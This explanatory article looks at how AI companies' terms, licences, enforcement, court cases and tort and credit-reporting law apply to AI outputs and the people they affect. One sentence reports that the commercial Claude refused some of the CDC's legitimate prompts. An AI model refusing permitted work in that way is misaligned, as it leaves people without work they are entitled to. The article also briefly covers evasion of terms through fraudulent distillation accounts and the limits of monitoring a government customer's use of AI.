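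As an exception to these limits, both companies promise to cover business customers' costs from some third-party claims that an output infringes intellectual property. This promise, called an indemnity, has exclusions, and OpenAI's *Service Terms* extend them to customers who should have known an output was likely to infringe. Neither company offers a similar indemnity for an output that is wrong about a person.

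Customers indemnify the AI companies in return. Under OpenAI's older terms, if a rejected loan applicant sued OpenAI over a rating from the software firm's application, the firm would have to cover the claim even if it had followed every rule. Anthropic requires this only when the claim relates to the customer's data or to a use that broke Anthropic's rules. This limit may make little difference in a credit case, because the claim is likely to concern the applicant's data.

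*The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examines the terms of 86 widely available tools. Nearly all allow the company to demand compensation from a user whose material or outputs infringe copyright, and the terms do not protect ordinary users against such claims, despite what some well-known companies say publicly. A substantial majority also rule out at least negligence claims, disclaim warranties, cap damages and require users to bring disputes where the company is based. The overwhelming majority let the company, but not the user, change the terms at any time.

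Some of the findings were milder than the two law professors had expected. About 51 per cent of the tools' terms require arbitration, which replaces a court with a private decision-maker, compared with 66 per cent in an earlier study of other online services. Class actions are barred by 47 per cent, compared with 65 per cent in that study. Newman and Sawicki still want lawmakers to void some one-sided terms and consider penalties for using them, because a void term can keep deterring people who don't know it is void.

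The companies have a reasonable case for moving some of this risk. The same model may write a birthday poem or rate a borrower, at the same price per word. The lender knows it is using the model to rate borrowers, can test the ratings on its past loans, and chooses how much to rely on them. If the developer had to insure every loan, it would have to charge every customer more or refuse to serve lenders. Anthropic describes its liability limits as "an essential basis of the bargain".

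This reasoning works best for a business with lawyers and test data. It works less well for faults that only the developer could find, such as an update that lowers the ratings of one group of applicants. It hardly works at all for an individual who clicks "I agree". Newman and Sawicki cite research in which only 0.2 per cent of internet users opened the linked terms. The applicant has not clicked anything, so he has not agreed to any of these limits.

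### How companies enforce their rules

Enforcement usually starts with software that looks for suspicious use. Anthropic's safeguards team can then warn a customer, slow or suspend its access, or close its account. Anthropic can suspend access as soon as it reasonably believes that a customer or one of the customer's users is breaking the rules, and it owes nothing for the resulting losses. Customers must also answer reasonable questions about who they are and how they use the service. OpenAI can ban a user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. It can also hear an appeal.

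Losing access is a serious threat to a firm whose product depends on one model, but the precautions that matter most to a loan applicant are the hardest for the developer to check, because it sees only what passes through its system. The developer may see the software firm submit 4,000 loan applications in a night and receive a rating for each, but not whether a loan officer read each rating the next morning or clicked "approve" on the whole list. It also cannot see the letter in which the lender was supposed to mention AI.

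An intermediary makes it harder for an AI developer to enforce its rules. If 300 lenders use a software firm's tool, their requests may all reach the developer under the firm's name. The developer may not be able to tell which lender is breaking the rules, and suspending the firm would also cut off the other 299. It can ask the firm to find the lender responsible, but the firm would be investigating its own paying customer. OpenAI now requires prior approval for intermediaries that give third parties direct access to its models. Applications that only use a model to power their own features do not need this approval, so most firms like this one would not need it.

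Some customers also insist that the developer keep none of their data. Software can still block a request as it arrives, but the developer can't review past requests for patterns. For example, a lender's rejection of nearly everyone from one district would show up only across thousands of loan ratings, not in any single one. The customers who most want secrecy, such as hospitals and intelligence agencies, often have good reasons for it, but they can also do the most harm.

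Automatic blocking can also obstruct legitimate users, because a filter that cannot tell them from malicious ones will either block the former or admit the latter. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic had to work with the agency and other firms to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

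### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A company can enforce its terms without reading a customer's data, as Microsoft did in its dispute with the Israeli military. In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence service, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Sources in the unit said the recordings had helped to prepare air strikes in Gaza.

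Microsoft's terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians. Three months earlier, the company had reported finding no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines. It now opened a second review. It examined its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, rather than the recordings, because it had promised customers privacy. It found support for parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of cloud storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

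On 25 September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He acknowledged that reporters had used information that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented it from accessing. Microsoft continued other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

Microsoft's terms had an effect even on a state's intelligence service, but the violation came to light because people inside the unit talked to journalists. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft could stop supplying services, but it could not retrieve the recordings or any assessment that Israeli officers had already made from them.

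### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, began before anyone alleged a violation. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had loosened its policy to let them analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but it still prohibited the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025, with both prohibitions in place, the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

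That autumn the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a term permitting "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put such a term in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might endanger national security, or might instead declare Claude essential to national security and compel Anthropic to supply it without restrictions.

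Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military. On 6 March the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The department's vendors had to remove Claude from systems such as Maven.

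#### Who should judge a lawful use

The government holds that elected leaders and the law decide how the armed forces fight. Congress can restrict surveillance, courts can review it, and voters can remove a president, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but told it that the department had other vendors that would never hold "any veto power" over it. There is also a practical worry that a commander might have to work out during an operation whether a supplier's definition of "autonomous" covers the mission.

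Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to help it move to another supplier. He gave two reasons for the prohibitions. One was that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given the harm a mistake might do. The other was that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote existing law.

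The first reason is the stronger one for a supplier to give, because a developer is well placed to know how its model fails. It resembles Company A's caveat that it validated its model only on one country's ports. The second reason is a judgement about what the law should be, and the company has less claim to special knowledge of that. The government can answer that Congress should fill any gap in the law. But under a "lawful use" limit, the government is the first to judge whether its own conduct is lawful, and lawyers can disagree sharply about that, as they have over the US boat strikes.

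OpenAI takes a position between the two. It argues in its principles for national security partnerships that accountable democratic institutions, not "a small group of private actors", should settle how governments use AI. But it refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, or the use of force without appropriate human judgement. These limits leave the state more room than Anthropic's. OpenAI rules out surveillance that is "unauthorized or unconstrained", so proper legal authority may make a difference. Its rule on force does not require a person to approve every action, as long as people make informed decisions about matters such as the type of target, the area and the duration.

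#### Two courts

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts on 9 March because two different statutes were involved. In California, Judge Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and misused the first statute. The official justification was a four-page memorandum that relied mainly on the idea that Anthropic kept backdoor access to Claude. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can inspect, and argued instead that it could not trust the company. Judge Lin also noted that the department had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation.

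The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result under the second statute, a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. In April it had refused to suspend the designation during an active military conflict. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk that the law covers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises the reasoning: balancing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary's job. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and that request was still pending on 20 November, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive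 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggest. Judge Lin accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers but objected to the wider punishment. The appeals court upheld the removal of Claude from the department's own supply chain. After the August ruling, a senior official insisted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported. The department had already completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June, according to MeriTalk. Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic's two prohibitions were wise. A company can insist on such limits, though it may lose a government customer that dislikes them.

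#### Limits that the company could not check

Even if the department had accepted the two prohibitions, Anthropic could not have enforced them by technical means. The department used Claude Gov, a special version of Claude, through other firms' platforms. Claude Gov had a safeguard that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the safeguard could not block anything. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the restrictions as "a purely contractual limit". They depended on the department keeping its word, and Anthropic would have learned of a violation only if someone in the government or at a partner firm reported it.

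When a company can see little of how an agency uses its models, OpenAI proposes that government oversight officials with suitable authority and expertise should be able to see that use. Where the risk is high, audit logs or software that detects misuse could help these officials. This is more realistic than expecting an intelligence agency to open its files to a supplier. However, the company then depends on the recipient's own government to find violations, and an official who finds one may be forbidden to tell the company.

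## Can a licence bind someone who only receives the output?

AI companies' terms mostly bind the people who use their systems. Service C never used Company A's system; it received one flag from Agency B and signed nothing. Suppose Company A's contract with Agency B made the three caveats binding, including the condition that the flag is only a lead for further inquiry. Service C ignored that condition, and Company A wants to hold it to account.

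The first obstacle is that courts in one country generally refuse to try another state for official acts such as detention. But Company A would have much the same difficulty with a recipient that has no such immunity, such as a private port operator, because most of the law it might rely on does not bind those who are not party to the licence.

### A contract binds those who made it

*Privity* is the rule that a contract binds only the parties to it. Agency B promised to respect the caveats and Service C did not, so Company A can sue only Agency B for breach. The exceptions to this rule concern benefits. Since 1999, an English statute has let an outsider enforce a term meant to benefit them, and American courts have a similar doctrine. Company A and Agency B could therefore give travellers a right to enforce the caveats, but a contract between the two companies could not impose a duty on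 Service C.

A claim against Agency B might not achieve much either. Agency B didn't break a promise by forwarding the flag, since the caveats allowed it. Even if the contract had forbidden it, Company A would struggle to show a loss, because the traveller suffered the loss.

The most detailed argument that AI companies' terms are weaker than they look is *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), by Princeton computer scientist Peter Henderson and Stanford law professor Mark Lemley. They note that a user can post a model's outputs online, where a competitor who never agreed to the terms can use them as it likes. Courts have sometimes enforced restrictions against later holders of a particular object or piece of software, but they dislike restrictions on things the supplier does not own, and AI companies usually disclaim ownership of outputs.

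Company A could try printing its terms on the flag and stating that anyone who reads it accepts them, but a court would probably not enforce them. American courts usually enforce terms that a user has clicked to accept, but not terms that merely appear somewhere on a website. In 2024 a court rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, a firm that had collected public Facebook and Instagram posts, because the account terms did not cover what the firm did while logged out.

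The reliable way to bind Service C is to have it sign a contract with Company A. Company A could use a flow-down term that forbids Agency B to forward a flag until the next recipient has promised Company A in writing to respect the caveats. This is practical when a few known organisations exchange flags, but it can't work if anyone can copy the output from a website.

### Copyright binds strangers, but there may be none

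Copyright applies to everyone, whether or not they have agreed to anything. If a programmer lets others copy her code only on certain conditions, someone who copies it without meeting them can infringe her copyright even if he never read the licence. Henderson and Lemley first argue that an AI company cannot do the same with its outputs, because it probably has no copyright in them.

American copyright law requires a human author. In 2023 the US Copyright Office compared a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. In its example, a user asks for a poem about copyright in Shakespeare's style, and the machine chooses the rhymes and the words. The Office therefore refuses to register material that a model produced from a prompt alone. If someone substantially rearranges or rewrites that material, the customer who did so, rather than the AI company, may own the human contribution.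 Many companies' terms give the customer whatever rights the company has in the output, and Anthropic and OpenAI have added the words "if any".

The law may differ in other countries. In 1988 the British Parliament gave copyright in some computer-generated works to whoever arranged their creation, although the government has since consulted on abolishing this protection.

Copyright would not protect a score of 82, even if an analyst had chosen it, because it does not cover a bare fact or number. It might protect a three-page written assessment that an analyst had heavily edited. But copyright would still give Company A little control over the detention, because Service C can read the assessment and detain the traveller without copying anything. Company A could complain only about copying, for instance into Service C's database, and would have to show that respecting the caveat was a condition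 of permission to copy, not a separate promise. American courts enforce such conditions through copyright only if they are closely connected to the copyright itself, and "do not detain anyone on this alone" has very little to do with copying.

Henderson and Lemley extend the argument to model weights, which matters if Company A hands over its model. An automated process sets these numbers, and they are functional, like a method or a procedure, which copyright does not cover. This step is more open to dispute, because copyright protects the ones and zeros of ordinary software even though nobody writes them by hand, and because a developer makes many choices about how to train a model. They answer that those ones and zeros translate code a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form.

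Meta once used copyright against people who were not party to its licence. In 2023 it sent takedown notices about unofficial copies of its first Llama model, but it gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the notices.

### Contract terms that imitate copyright

Henderson and Lemley's next argument applies even to people who did sign. US federal copyright law overrides, or *preempts*, state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Contract law is state law, so a company may be unable to use a contract to gain control that copyright law denies it. The rule also covers material without copyright. Congress left facts and ideas free for everyone to use, and the rule would achieve little if a company could restrict their use through its terms of service.

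Courts disagree about how far a licence can reach. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that came in the box with a telephone database and forbade commercial use. It reasoned that copyright restricts everyone, while a contract affects only those who agree to it. The court added that the licence would not bind someone who found the disc in the street. Many courts have followed this decision.

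In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York took a stricter view in a case somewhat like the traveller's. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, complained that Google had violated its terms by obtaining its transcriptions through an intermediary and showing them in search results. Genius did not own the lyrics. The court rejected its contract claim, holding that Genius was using it to try to control copying, which is a matter for copyright law.

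The social network X sued Bright Data for collecting and selling X users' public posts, which X did not own. In 2024 William Alsup, a judge in California, found that X's claims would frustrate the purposes of copyright law. In his view, X was trying to set up "its own private copyright system", which would let it restrict access to public information and deprive others of fair use, the right to use some copyrighted material without permission.

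These cases are a problem for any company that wants its terms to bind whoever receives an output. The court in *ProCD* enforced the licence because it bound only those who had agreed to it. The further a company extends a term to people who have not agreed to it, the more the term resembles copyright and the weaker this reason for enforcing it becomes.

Henderson and Lemley think courts are least likely to enforce bans on using outputs to train a rival model. Such bans control copying, and they also restrict competition, which gives courts a separate reason to refuse. A ban on impersonating real people or writing malicious code has a better chance, because its purpose is to prevent harm. By that reasoning, the condition that a flag be treated only as a lead should be fairly likely to hold against Agency B, since it concerns what officers may do to people. A bare ban on forwarding the flag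 is less likely to hold, because copyright already grants control over distribution.

### When a stranger knows of the promise

Someone outside a contract who deliberately gets a party to break it can be liable for *interference* with it. The English courts established this in *Lumley v Gye* (1853), in which a theatre manager sued a rival for luring away an opera singer who had promised to sing only for him. The claimant generally has to show that the outsider knew about the contract and meant to cause the breach.

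Suppose Company A's contract forbids Agency B to forward flags, and an official at Service C who has read the contract persuades Agency B to send one anyway. Company A then has an arguable claim against Service C. It has no such claim if Agency B sends the flag unasked, or merely because Service C ignored the caveat about leads, since ignoring the caveat did not cause Agency B to break a promise.

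In the United States, preemption can also defeat a claim of interference with contract. X's claim against Bright Data failed along with its others. Henderson and Lemley expect most such claims over AI outputs to fail. They also see little use here for the federal law against computer hacking. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to use a computer system do not break that law merely by using what they find there for a forbidden purpose.

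Confidentiality is more promising for Company A. Under English law, a duty of confidence does not depend on a contract. In the *Spycatcher* case of 1988, about a former MI5 officer's memoirs, Lord Goff explained that the duty arises when someone receives information with notice that it is confidential, and it is just in the circumstances to hold him to that. It can bind a stranger who receives the information from someone breaking a confidence, if he knows this or deliberately avoids finding out. American trade secret law can similarly reach a person who uses a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came through someone with a duty to keep it secret or limit its use. Trade secret law has also not been preempted.

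The wording of a caveat therefore matters. "This flag is only a lead" describes how reliable the flag is. "Company A supplies this flag in confidence, for further inquiries only" also gives Service C notice of a duty. English courts can stop a recipient from using confidential information for a purpose other than the one for which it was given, so the second wording might stop Service C from detaining someone on the basis of the flag, as well as from disclosing it. This works like originator control, except that a court might help enforce it.

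Confidentiality only works for secret information, so it fails for anything the customer may freely publish, which includes most of what people generate with a chatbot. A trade secret must also be valuable because competitors do not know it, and a suspicion about one traveller may not have that kind of value. American law also lets people work out a trade secret by studying a product they obtained lawfully.

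Secrecy can also harm the affected person. The traveller's lawyer will want to see the flag and its caveats, and Service C could cite Company A's confidentiality as a reason to refuse. English law allows disclosure in the public interest, but the lawyer would first have to know that the material exists.

### Outputs in the RAIL, Llama and Gemma licences

Developers who publish their weights cannot close a user's account, so they depend heavily on licences. These licences often mention outputs, but one that restricts how an output is used does not necessarily bind everyone who receives it.

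*Responsible AI licences*, or RAIL licences, let anyone download a model but forbid certain uses. The 2022 licence for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, forbids using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". It makes users accountable for what later happens to their outputs, and it bars uses of an output that would break the licence. Users must pass on these restrictions when they share the model, but not when they share only an output. If a clinic uses the model to produce a diagnosis and emails it to an insurer, the clinic has broken the licence, but the insurer has not agreed to its terms.

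Meta's 2023 licence for Llama 2 forbade the licensee to use the model "or any output or results" to improve any other large language model. Meta lifted the ban with Llama 3.1 in 2024, but required developers of derivative models to put "Llama" at the start of the model's name. Both rules are addressed to "you", the licensee. Someone who was not a licensee and found Llama 2's answers in a public dataset could train on them without breaking any promise to Meta.

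Under Google's April 2024 terms for Gemma, its family of downloadable models, Google "claims no rights in Outputs", and the licensee and its users are "solely responsible for Outputs and their subsequent uses". These provisions allocate responsibility between Google and its licensee but place no restriction on someone who only receives the output.

However, the Gemma terms also treat a new model as a derivative of Gemma if its developer trained it on Gemma's outputs to make it perform similarly. Of the three licences, this comes closest to a condition that applies to whoever receives the output. Under this wording, a developer who trained an imitation on Gemma's answers from a public dataset would have made a derivative subject to Google's terms. But that developer never accepted those terms, and Google has disclaimed any rights in the answers.

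Licences for open weights may also fail to bind people who download unofficial copies. Official download pages usually make people click to accept the terms, but others often upload copies with the terms altered or missing. An open-source licence normally still applies to such copies, because anyone who ignores it loses permission to copy the work. If weights have no copyright, as Henderson and Lemley argue, people don't need that permission to copy them.

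### Disputes over training rival models

When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce its terms, though companies had closed accounts and made threats. Since then, the most serious disputes have concerned *distillation*, training a model on another model's answers.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of breaking its terms by using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). Anthropic called distillation in general a legitimate training method (Fortune, 2026), but argued that this use of it also undermined US export controls. A few months later it accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of using nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts for the same purpose.

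Anthropic took the second accusation to two US senators. Gizmodo's *Everyone Wants to Build AI Using Someone Else’s Work* observed that the company did not accuse its competitors of anything "definitively illegal" in either case. In April the White House had promised to work with private companies against large-scale distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also sharing information that month to detect it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

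This is roughly what Henderson and Lemley would have predicted. They thought AI companies would hesitate to sue because they train their own models on other people's websites, sometimes against those websites' terms. If a company won such a case, it might strengthen the terms that others could use against it, and if it lost, it might establish that its own terms were worthless.

These disputes do not test whether a licence binds someone who never agreed to its terms, though, because the accused companies allegedly opened accounts. A closer parallel to Service C would be a developer that trained on Claude's answers after somebody else had posted them. Anthropic could not close an account or enforce a promise in that case, because the developer would not have opened an account or promised anything.

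Suppliers do sue over AI training when the defendant signed a contract. The legal data supplier Fastcase licensed its database to a company called Alexi. It now alleges that Alexi breached the licence by using the database to train and run a competing research product. Alexi has denied any breach, according to the law firm Proskauer.

The best reply to Henderson and Lemley is that businesses should be free to make their own bargains. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, calls this the strongest defence of such contracts, but urges courts to scrutinise those that give AI companies exclusive control over what their models learn. Company A and Agency B could plausibly negotiate as equals. When Alsup ruled against X, whose standard terms applied to hundreds of millions of people, he expressly set aside "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". The preemption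 argument is therefore weaker against a negotiated contract for border flags than against a chatbot's terms of use. *Shadow Derivatives* answers that even large customers can usually bargain over price but rarely over restrictions on use. The reply seems right where real bargaining takes place, but it protects only the promises between Company A and Agency B, since Service C took no part in the bargain.

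Terms can also influence people without a court's help. A company can cut off access, a business may comply to avoid a lawsuit it would probably win, and research suggests that people feel bound by contracts even when the law would not enforce them. Henderson and Lemley accept this but think it has the wrong effect, because conscientious researchers may give up legitimate safety tests that the terms forbid, while people who want to do harm carry on.

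### Legislation and California's compulsory terms

Henderson and Lemley would rather legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. A statute goes through a political process, whereas a company writes its terms to suit itself and enforces them only when it wants to. Henderson and Lemley suspect that companies will enforce bans on competition long before bans on harmful use. A statute also binds people who signed nothing, so it avoids the problem of privity.

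They concede that if private terms fail, developers have even fewer ways to prevent harmful misuse. American legislatures cannot fill the whole gap, because the First Amendment protects some hate speech and disinformation that a private contract could forbid. They also regret that open-source licences for AI may fail too.

Legislation is also limited in the traveller's case because Service C's own rules allow the detention, and the legislature of Company A's country cannot change them. That legislature can regulate the handover, for example by forbidding Agency B to forward a flag until Service C has signed an undertaking.

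California has used legislation to make certain licence terms compulsory. Its AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires developers to put a *latent disclosure*, a hidden record of origin, in images, video and audio that their systems generate. A developer might comply and then license its system to a firm that switches the disclosure off. The original licence rule, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, dealt with this in three steps:

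1. The developer had to require by contract that the licensee keep the system able to include the disclosure.
2. If the developer knew that a licensee had removed this ability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering it.
3. The licensee then had to stop using the system.

A developer that broke the Act faced a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counted as a separate violation, according to the National Law Review. Public enforcers could also ask a court to stop a licensee that carried on after losing its licence, according to TechInformed.

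The Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but a 2025 amendment delayed it to 2 August 2026. On 30 September 2026, California enacted SB 1000, which took effect immediately. It extended the Act from developers with more than a million monthly users to developers of any size whose generative systems are publicly accessible in California. It also rewrote the obligations concerning licensees, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), so the three steps above describe the Act as it stood before 30 September.

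Henderson and Lemley argued that if a developer cannot enforce the contract term, the original rule is only a "best-effort approach" that gives licensees little reason to comply. This seems too harsh, because the third step was a statutory duty on the licensee, and public enforcers could take a licensee to court without relying on copyright or on the developer's willingness to sue. The rule was weaker against someone who downloaded a re-uploaded copy of an open model, because that person may not have been a licensee. The 2025 amendment addressed part of this gap with a separate duty on platforms that host AI systems, starting on 1 January 2027.

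The licence rule governed firms that run a system, not people who receive its output. A newspaper that is sent an AI-generated photograph does not become a licensee by printing it. The disclosure requirement also covers only images, video and audio, so it would not apply to a flag consisting of a traveller's name and a score.

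## When do US and English law hold the maker of a report liable for another's decision?

Service C and the traveller have no contract with Company A, but they may still be able to sue it. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, does not require a contract, and a few statutes impose duties on anyone who sells reports about people. Judges have been more cautious about imposing liability for careless statements than for careless driving, because people can copy a statement and rely on it in ways its maker never imagined.

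### Careless reports and the people who rely on them

The accountants Touche, Niven & Co. certified the balance sheet of a New York rubber importer and supplied 32 copies, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders. The importer was insolvent, and a lender called Ultramares, which had seen a copy before advancing money, lost what it lent. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that the accountants were not liable to Ultramares for carelessness, because they owed a duty of care to their client but not to every lender who might see a copy. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He still let Ultramares take a fraud claim to trial, because accountants who certify something they do not genuinely believe can be liable to lenders they have never met.

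Nine years earlier, Cardozo had ruled against public weighers who overstated the weight of some beans. The seller had hired them, but they knew the buyer would pay according to their certificate, and they sent him a copy. Unlike the defendants in *Ultramares*, the weighers knew who would rely on their certificate and for what.

English law accepted a similar duty in *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964). An advertising agency wanted to know whether its client Easipower could pay its bills, so the agency's bank asked Easipower's bank, Heller. Heller gave a favourable reference, but Easipower failed and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords held that someone with special skill who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to a person who reasonably relies on it, even if nobody paid for it. The agency still lost the case, because Heller had given the reference "without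 responsibility".

In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), the Lords limited this duty. Caparo had bought shares in an electronics company and then taken it over, relying on audited accounts that showed a profit when the company had allegedly made a loss. The Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty as an investor, because the law requires audits so that shareholders can supervise a company's managers, not so that people can choose shares. The maker of a statement usually owes a duty only if they know, or can infer, that the statement will reach a particular person or group in connection with a particular kind of transaction, and that the recipient will probably rely on it without making independent enquiries.

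Section 552 of the Second Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, sets a similar rule. A business that carelessly supplies false information is liable only to the person or limited group it means to guide, or knows its customer means to guide. It need not know their names. It is liable only for losses in the intended transaction or one much like it. Many states follow this rule, but New York still requires something closer to direct dealings.

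Service C would therefore have to show that Company A knew Agency B passed flags to foreign border services. In a 2018 UK Supreme Court case, a London casino wanted to know whether a gambler's cheques were good, and had an associated company ask his bank so that the enquiry would not mention gambling. The bank vouched for him up to £1.6 million a week, although he had no money there, and the casino lost about £800,000. The court held that the bank owed the casino nothing because it had no reason to suspect that anyone except the named company would rely on the reference. This protects providers from liability to people they had no reason to expect would rely on their reports, but it also gives Company A a reason not to ask where its flags go.

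### The person whom the report describes

These rules protect people who relied on a report. The traveller never saw the flag, and he lost his freedom because someone else relied on it. Requiring reliance keeps the number of possible claimants small, which was Cardozo's concern. But it favours the party that could have tested the report, bought a better one or negotiated a warranty, none of which the traveller could do.

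The House of Lords made an exception in *Spring v. Guardian Assurance* (1994). A former insurance salesman failed to get a new job after his old firm carelessly described him as a man of little or no integrity. The Lords held that the firm owed him a duty of care, but several of them relied on the employment relationship, which Company A does not have with the traveller.

Affected people can also sue for defamation. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet told five subscribers that a building contractor was bankrupt, because a 17-year-old employee had confused the contractor with one of its former workers. In 1985 the US Supreme Court upheld an award of $350,000. The traveller would find it harder to sue, because a score of 82, unlike a statement that someone is bankrupt, may not be plainly true or false. Many US states also protect reports that a business gives in good faith to someone with a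 legitimate interest in them.

American law extends liability further when the harm is physical. Under section 311 of the same Restatement, the maker of a careless statement can be liable to people he should expect to be endangered when someone else acts on it. In 1997 the Supreme Court of California applied this rule to school officials who had written glowing references for an administrator, allegedly knowing of complaints about sexual misconduct. Another school hired him, and a 13-year-old pupil said that he assaulted her there. She had never seen the references, but the court allowed her claim to proceed. The traveller could try a similar argument if Service C's guards injured him, but it is less likely to work if he lost only his liberty and his wages.

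### A statute whose duties follow the report

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) in 1970, when one company held files on 45 million Americans that included gossip from their neighbours about drinking and adultery. The Act regulates *consumer reporting agencies*, such as credit bureaus and background-check firms, and the businesses that use their reports. Its duties apply at each stage of a report's journey:

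1. An agency may supply a report only for a permissible purpose, such as a decision about credit, insurance or employment. Each customer must identify itself, certify its purpose and promise not to use the report for anything else. If the agency has reasonable grounds to doubt the stated purpose, it must refuse.
2. When the agency prepares the report, it must follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy".
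3. A reseller must tell the original agency who the final user is and what the report is for. It must also have procedures to ensure that it resells only for permissible purposes, and make reasonable efforts to verify them.
4. A business that decides against someone because of a report must tell them so, name the agency, and explain their right to a free copy and to dispute errors. An employer must do more. It needs the applicant's written permission to obtain the report, and it must provide a copy of the report before rejecting the applicant, as Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* explains.
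5. If the person disputes something, the agency must investigate, normally within 30 days, and correct or delete what it finds to be wrong or cannot verify.

The Act does not make an agency responsible for a lender's decision, and the notice to a rejected borrower must state that the agency did not make it. The agency and the lender each have their own duties, and the borrower can often sue over a breach. A careless violator is liable for actual losses, while a wilful one can owe between $100 and $1,000 per person without proof of loss, plus punitive damages. In return, the Act restricts defamation and negligence claims over information that people obtain through its disclosure procedures, unless someone acted with malice.

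The traveller would benefit from most of these rules. Under the third, Company A would learn that Service C existed, much as it would under originator control, and a court could enforce the rule. But a border detention is not one of the decisions that make a report a consumer report, so the Act probably would not cover the flag. If Company A sold the same flag to a shipping firm considering him for a job, the Act might well apply.

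Whether a report reaches a third party also affects who can sue over it. The credit bureau TransUnion compared people's names with a US government list of suspected terrorists, drug traffickers and other security threats, and put alerts on the files of those whose names matched. In 2021 the US Supreme Court considered a class of 8,185 people with misleading alerts. It held that the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses could sue in federal court over the reports' accuracy. The other 6,332 could not, because an inaccurate alert that nobody outside the company had seen did not cause them concrete harm.

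### When an AI score is a consumer report

A score, whether calculated by a person or a model, is a consumer report if it meets three conditions. It must concern a person's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life. It must be used, expected to be used or collected to help decide whether that person is eligible for credit, insurance, a job or another listed purpose. And it must come from a consumer reporting agency, a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply such reports to others.

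The third condition is the main dispute in a lawsuit against Eightfold AI, which sells recruiting software to more than 100 employers. Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued in January 2026. Their lawyers, Outten & Golden and Towards Justice, describe the software in the *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*. A language model compares an applicant's experience with the job. The software then evaluates features such as overlapping skills, the applicant's likely future job titles, and resemblance to people who have done the job well. Finally, a model trained on tens of millions of past applications turns these features into a "Match Score" between 0 and 5. The plaintiffs allege that employers typically review only highly ranked candidates.

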